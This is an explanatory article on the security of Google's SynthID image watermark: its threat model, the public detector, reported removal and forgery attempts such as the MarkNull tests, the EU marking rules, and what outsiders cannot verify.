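The paper's threat model covers attempts to remove or forge the watermark, copy the networks, extract secret keys or change the hidden message. An attacker may know anything from the detector's answers to the full weights of both networks. Some attackers may also have the same picture with and without the mark, which makes attacks considerably easier.

Gowal and colleagues tried to defend against stronger attacks than they expect in practice. They looked for weaknesses themselves and added the attacks they found to their automated tests. They also made sure that SynthID withstands weak forms of regeneration, such as passing a picture through an ordinary autoencoder.

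The main goal in the SynthID paper is to make black-box attacks require too many resources to carry out on a large scale. The paper does not claim to stop a determined white-box attacker. It names adversarial examples, substitute models and regeneration as tools an attacker might use, but gives no success rate for any of them, so it has no adaptive test to compare with those of Lukas and colleagues.

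Much of this protection depends on Google keeping SynthID's encoder and decoder networks private. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) cites the usual security principle that everything except the key should be public. By that standard, an attacker should be able to study both networks.

To resist forgery, Google trains the encoder to make each mark depend on the picture, so that a mark copied from one picture should fail on another. This addresses the weakness that Zhang, Dong and colleagues found in StegaStamp, but it may not be enough. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one marked picture and is designed to work even when the mark depends on the picture. Forgers have also needed only one picture to copy marks embedded in the starting noise.

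The paper describes a second check that Google explored, which compares the picture with stored fingerprints of images that Google's models have generated. A forger would then have to imitate both the mark and a picture in the database. But storing fingerprints is expensive, and false matches become more common as the database grows, so Google would have to delete older entries.

Google can update the decoder at any time, but it cannot change marks already in circulation, so a weakness in the encoder remains in every picture the encoder has marked.

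### A detector open to everyone

In *SynthID Detector*, Kohli (2025) announced a detector that Google first offered to journalists, media professionals and researchers. Google later let everyone check images in the Gemini app, as described in its post *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. On 7 October 2026 it opened a separate website to the public, which Kohli (2026) presents in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* as a way to recognise content from Google's AI and its partners' tools.

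Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the partners are OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and that Apple will join "soon". Google says it has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, and that its checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handle over a million requests a day. The SynthID Detector website covers more companies than the earlier tools, since Gemini detects only Google's marks and OpenAI's checker detects only OpenAI's, as Simons (2026) notes in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

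A photograph with one small AI edit can get the same positive result as a fully generated picture, because Google's sample result uses the phrase "was made or edited with Google AI" for both. The sample result also includes a warning that the file may have changed since. If the site finds no mark, the picture may be genuine, it may come from a generator that does not use SynthID, or someone may have removed the mark.

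SynthID's hidden mark has become more important since August 2026, when Google made the visible one optional. *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reports that SynthID remains in the file. *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (Gizchina, 2026) reports that the C2PA data, a record of the file's origin stored alongside the picture, also remains. But Gowal and colleagues point out that such data is often lost by accident and is trivial to remove. A picture with neither this data nor the visible mark has only SynthID to identify it.

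### The marking duty in the EU

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that it can be detected as artificial. In the July blog post *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) says the Act becomes enforceable in August 2026. He also expects the rules to eventually make AI companies offer free checks to everyone in the EU, which would prevent them from keeping their detectors private.

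### What attackers learn from the answers

A public detector lets an attacker test whether a removal attempt has worked. *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, gives an early example from the music industry. The Secure Digital Music Initiative offered a public detector around 2001, and people used its results to defeat the watermarks without knowing how they worked.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) measured this advantage for text watermarks. Attackers who got only yes-or-no answers from the detector could try stronger and stronger changes until the mark disappeared, so they damaged the text less than attackers who had to guess. Their attempts at forgery did no better than chance. When attackers could see everything inside the detector, removal succeeded about 100% of the time and forgery up to 79%.

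The result for removal probably carries over to images, because an attacker can strengthen a change to a picture just as gradually. The result for forgery is less reassuring, because Quiring and colleagues showed that yes-or-no answers can be enough to forge simple additive image watermarks. SynthID's marks vary with the picture and are much harder to map, but no one has published a test of how many queries a forger would need.

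Google's paper suggests limiting queries per second. That would slow an attacker who needs many thousands of answers, but would hardly affect one who needs only a few, like the entrants in the NeurIPS contest. A limit also has to cover every place people can check for SynthID, including Search, Gemini, Chrome and the new website.

Users of the website have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. This would let Google count each person's queries, although an attacker could open several accounts. When Simons asked about other ways to use the site, Google only confirmed that users have to sign in, so the requirement may not be meant to prevent attacks.

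According to Simons, Google has said that the detector can highlight the parts of an image that contain the mark. This helps someone checking a partly edited photograph, but it could also show attackers which parts they still need to alter.

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proposes a detector for diffusion watermarks that reveals less to an attacker. It runs two checks, only one of which uses the owner's long-term secret. The thresholds are set so that any change large enough to affect the secret check almost certainly affects the other check too. In practice, the detector's answers therefore depend only on the other check and reveal nothing useful about the long-term secret. An attacker can still find out whether a particular picture passes. The proof also does not apply to a pair of trained networks like SynthID's,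 because it relies on the structure of the code in the watermark.

### Claims of removal and forgery

In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have worked out SynthID's pattern and to be able to weaken it or copy it onto other pictures. According to AI Directory's *Developer claims Google SynthID watermark can be copied or weakened*, the developer had no special access and compared about 200 images from Gemini. A Google spokesperson replied, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Weatherbed's article for The Verge, *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, answers its title question with "Kind of, but not really."

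The two statements are partly compatible, because a tool could weaken some marks without removing them systematically. Averaging has exposed the patterns of other watermarks, including Tree-Ring. It should work less well on SynthID if the mark really changes with each picture, but part of the mark could still be the same in every picture. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) also mentions online tools advertised as removing SynthID, but the advertising is little evidence that they work.

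*MarkNull*, an August 2026 paper by researchers at two Canadian universities, reports a more systematic test. The researchers applied nine attacks to 20 images from Imagen 3, an older Google model, and used Gemini to check for the watermark. The attacks were not designed for SynthID and did not use the detector's output. Eight of the nine removed the watermark from all 20 images.

With only 20 images, the 95% confidence interval for the removal rate of each of the eight attacks runs from 83% to 100%. Even 83% would be a serious failure for a system meant to resist black-box attacks. The ninth attack, which rebuilds the picture with an autoencoder, removed no marks. This fits Google's statement that it had prepared for that kind of regeneration, and the results suggest that the preparation did not extend to stronger kinds.

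The attacks altered the pictures. A milder version of the attack in *MarkNull* still removed every mark, with a PSNR of 25.4 decibels, or a typical error of about 5% of the pixel range. The paper describes the visual quality as high, and many people would probably accept such a picture if they had never seen the original. The researchers said they would report the weakness to Google.

Gemini can recognise its own pictures without the watermark. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), it identified all its own images even after the researchers had removed the visible logo and neutralised SynthID, apparently from flaws in the pictures themselves. If Gemini also relied on such clues in the *MarkNull* test, it would have reported too many marks, so the eight successes would stand but the autoencoder's failure would be less certain.

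Neither *MarkNull* nor *Beyond Generation* tested forgery, so the main public evidence that someone can forge a SynthID mark is the developer's claim, which Google denies.

### What outsiders cannot check

The published robustness figures are for SynthID-O, and Google has not shown that the version in its own products performs equally well. Outsiders also cannot verify how well the system withstands white-box attacks, because they would need access to its networks. A new test would be needed to show whether Google has improved the decoder since the *MarkNull* test.

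The false positive rate of the public website is also unknown. The paper sets the rate at 0.1% to compare watermarks, and Gowal and colleagues write that they are interested in rates far below 1%. Even at 0.1%, a busy service would wrongly label some pictures every day, and a news photographer would have no simple way to prove that their picture had been mislabelled.

Outsiders could estimate this rate by uploading photographs they know are unmarked. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need to test about 3,000 photographs without a false alarm. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million, again without a false alarm. A query limit strict enough to hold back attackers would rule out the larger test, unless Google gave independent testers special access.
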